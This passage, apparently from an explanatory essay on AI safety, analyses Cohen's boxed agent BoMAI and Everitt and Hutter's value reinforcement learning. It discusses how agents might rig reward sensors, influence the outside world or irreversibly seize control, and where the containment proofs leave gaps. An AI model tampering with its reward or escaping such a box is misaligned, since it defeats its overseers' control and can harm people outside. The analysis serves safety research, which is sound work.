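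The safety result depends on the **Space Requirements Assumption**. Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate world-model. The assumption is that any non-benign model uses more space than $\mu$ if it is accurate enough about what will happen given how BoMAI actually behaves. This accuracy condition is strict, requiring the model's probability for every event in the whole future to be within some small $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. The intuition is that an accurate model has to simulate the room, and simulating outside events as well takes extra memory.

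### The lemma and the theorem

A lemma shows that a severe penalty on space probably keeps the larger models from ranking first in the long run. The proof combines all the models that use more space than $\mu$ into one hypothesis, $\rho$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ratio of $\mu$'s prior weight to $\rho$'s grows without limit. False hypotheses can gain weight relative to the truth by luck, but the probability that $\rho$'s weight relative to $\mu$'s reaches $c$ times its starting value infinitely often is at most $1/c$. If $\mu$ starts with more than 100 times the weight of $\rho$, there is at least a 99 percent chance that after some episode none of the larger models ever ranks first again.

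The Eventual Benignity theorem follows in a few steps. After enough episodes, BoMAI's top model is almost certain to be very accurate about BoMAI's actual course of behavior. By the lemma, it also probably uses no more space than $\mu$. But by the Space Requirements Assumption, any non-benign model that is this accurate uses more space than $\mu$. The top model must therefore be benign:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{after some episode, the top model is always benign}) = 1$$

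Honest experience can't distinguish the given number from the stored number under either the universal prior or BoMAI's prior. But BoMAI's prior separates the two by how much memory each hypothesis needs, so the proof does not require BoMAI ever to try tampering and fail.

### Evidence for the memory assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems for agents that learn from reward. For each problem, they looked at the solutions on the public leaderboard that scored above the median and used a neural network, and picked the one that used the least memory. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state.

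The smallest network that performed well was generally wider in environments with more state dimensions. It had a width of 8 in Pendulum, which has three dimensions, and 400 in BipedalWalker, which has 24. The ten data points don't show a clean relationship, though. A harder version of BipedalWalker also has 24 dimensions, but its network was 1,600 wide, so difficulty seems to matter as well as size. Two versions of a lunar landing problem both have eight dimensions, but their networks were 64 and 128 wide.

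This evidence is very indirect. The networks mostly choose actions or estimate how good actions are, so their size doesn't measure how much memory a program needs to predict an environment. Leaderboard entrants also had no particular reason to make their networks as small as possible. And the assumption concerns one room, modeled with and without the world around it, whereas the data compare pendulums with walking robots. Cohen and colleagues offer the data mainly to show that the assumption is testable. They suggest a better test, in which one environment contains another, but had found no existing data of that kind.

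The intuition behind the assumption has a further weakness. It compares a model of the room with an equally good model of the room and its surroundings, but the assumption compares a perfect model with every model that is accurate about what BoMAI actually does. The perfect model must predict the room correctly under all possible sequences of actions. A rival might save memory by modeling actions that BoMAI never takes less precisely, and use the saved memory to represent a crude dependence on the outside world.

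A commenter raised a similar objection to the design that penalized time. They imagined a world-model that predicts accurately for actions a person might take, but saves computation by giving zero reward to certain other actions, which discourages BoMAI from taking them. Cohen replied that such a model is benign unless it discourages actions because of their effects on the outside world, in which case the Useless Computation Assumption excludes it. The newer design relies on the memory assumption to exclude such models, and nobody has proved that assumption from anything simpler.

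### Simulated beings and the penalty

Cohen's penalty on computation was also his main reply to the argument that beings inside a program might take control of its predictions. A program that simulates a civilization, lets it run some prediction method, and later lets it deviate is slower than a program that only runs the method, because it does the same work and more. Cohen was 97 percent confident that running a method inside a simulated world would at least double the time. He added that BoMAI's reliance on a single model helps, because several such programs can't combine their weights to influence it.

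Christiano replied that a time penalty could give the beings an advantage. Suppose the laws of physics take $n$ bits to write down, and a fast approximation of them takes a much larger number, $N$. A program that contains the approximation directly needs all $N$ bits, while a program whose inhabitants discover the laws and then derive the approximation by reasoning needs little more than $n$. Cohen thought that a plain search for good approximations would also have a short description, so the beings would be unnecessary. Neither side calculated the lengths of these programs. One participant in the exchange suggested that a time penalty works reliably only if it is so severe that program length hardly matters.

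It isn't clear that Cohen's reply applies to the later design, because the prior penalizes memory use only during episodes. Between episodes, simulated beings could think indefinitely on the unlimited tape without penalty and leave a compact method of prediction on the short tape. If their program would make BoMAI act on the outside world, the theorem rules it out only because of the Space Requirements Assumption.

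### Before the limit

The theorem guarantees benign models only after some unspecified episode. When Dai asked how long this would take, Cohen had no concrete bound. A harsher penalty makes the final result more certain but delays it. Suppose the true model needs a million more cells than a crude one. With $\beta = 1/1{,}024$, each extra cell adds a ten-bit penalty, so the true model starts ten million bits behind. If its predictions are better by 1,000 bits per episode, it catches up after 10,000 episodes. Lowering $\beta$ to about one in a million doubles the wait.

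In the meantime, BoMAI plans with models that are not accurate enough for the assumption to apply. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to be harmless in this period too. Episodes led by the mentor could easily teach it that opening the door early means no more reward, long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. But these episodes would not rule out $\nu^\dagger$, which also predicts rewards of zero after the door opens unless someone edits them. BoMAI's ignorance of the outside world offers better, but temporary, protection.

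A commenter on the 2019 version argued that the theorem would hold even without Cohen's special measures, because a false model loses weight whenever BoMAI acts on it and the prediction fails, so BoMAI can make such a mistake only a finite number of times. Cohen answered that his proof, unlike this argument, doesn't require any dangerous behavior along the way. The commenter's point still shows that a guarantee about the limit is weak, because one successful seizure might be irreversible.

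Choosing $\beta$ is also a problem. The theorem guarantees that a small enough value works, but doesn't specify how small. For the time-penalizing version, Cohen advised starting with a very low $\beta$ and raising it gradually. When $\beta$ is extremely low, the penalty is so severe that the top model just outputs random bits, so the agent is useless but harmless. A commenter objected that the designers wouldn't know at what value the agent became dangerous, and couldn't safely find out by trial and error.

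### A prior over goals

BoMAI still maximizes reward, and the designer changes only its beliefs about where reward comes from. In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, so the designer also needs a prior over goals. For a state $s$, $B(r \mid s)$ is the agent's probability of observing reward $r$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is its probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$. $C(r \mid s)$ is the sum of the prior weights $C(u)$ of the utility functions $u$ that assign $r$ to $s$.

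The consistency condition is that these beliefs match in every state where the equipment is untouched:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

The agent may then take an action only if the same equation holds in every state that the action might lead to. Under this constraint, the value of an action $a$ reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that $a$ leads to state $s$. The observed reward no longer appears. Everitt and Hutter compare the underlying principle to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk there should change your beliefs, but merely deciding to look should not.

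In one of their examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position, which is worth 0, or lose the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values it at 1. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show 1. It then takes the 1 as proof that losing was good, so this plan has an expected utility of 1. The constraint rules out this plan and any other rigging that makes a reading of 1 certain while the agent is still unsure that the position is worth 1. Losing without rigging the sensor has an expected utility of $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

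The designer has to supply a prior $C(u)$ that is consistent with $B$, but doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find out whether the agent believes its sensors are intact. One way to find $C(u)$ is to pick some states in which the equipment is certainly untouched, take the agent's predictions of reward in those states, and solve a set of linear equations. The number of states must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards.

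Everitt and Hutter tried this in a small simulation with ten utility functions and seven rewards, where two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state in which a rigged sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with an intact sensor.

With infinitely many utility functions and a finite set of rewards, no finite number of trusted states would be enough. The designer could instead start from $C(u)$ and derive $B$ from it, but would then have to specify how each state of the equipment distorts the reward, which Everitt and Hutter fear is too hard in most settings. They also suggest that two Solomonoff-style priors, one over environments and one over utility functions, might be consistent enough. They leave open both this question and the extension from a single action to a whole lifetime.

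If $C$ did favour short programs, program length would matter again. One utility function gives 1 to every state in which key 1 is down, and honest work supports it as well as it supports the function that values good translations. The constraint still forbids pressing the key as long as $C$ leaves real doubt about which function is right, even if the intended function isn't the most probable. But if a designer can make $B$ and $C$ match only approximately, the constraint has to tolerate small differences. With a tolerance of 1 percent, a seven-bit lead for the key's utility function is enough to permit the key press. With the 50-bit lead from the earlier invented example, the difference would be less than one part in a trillion.
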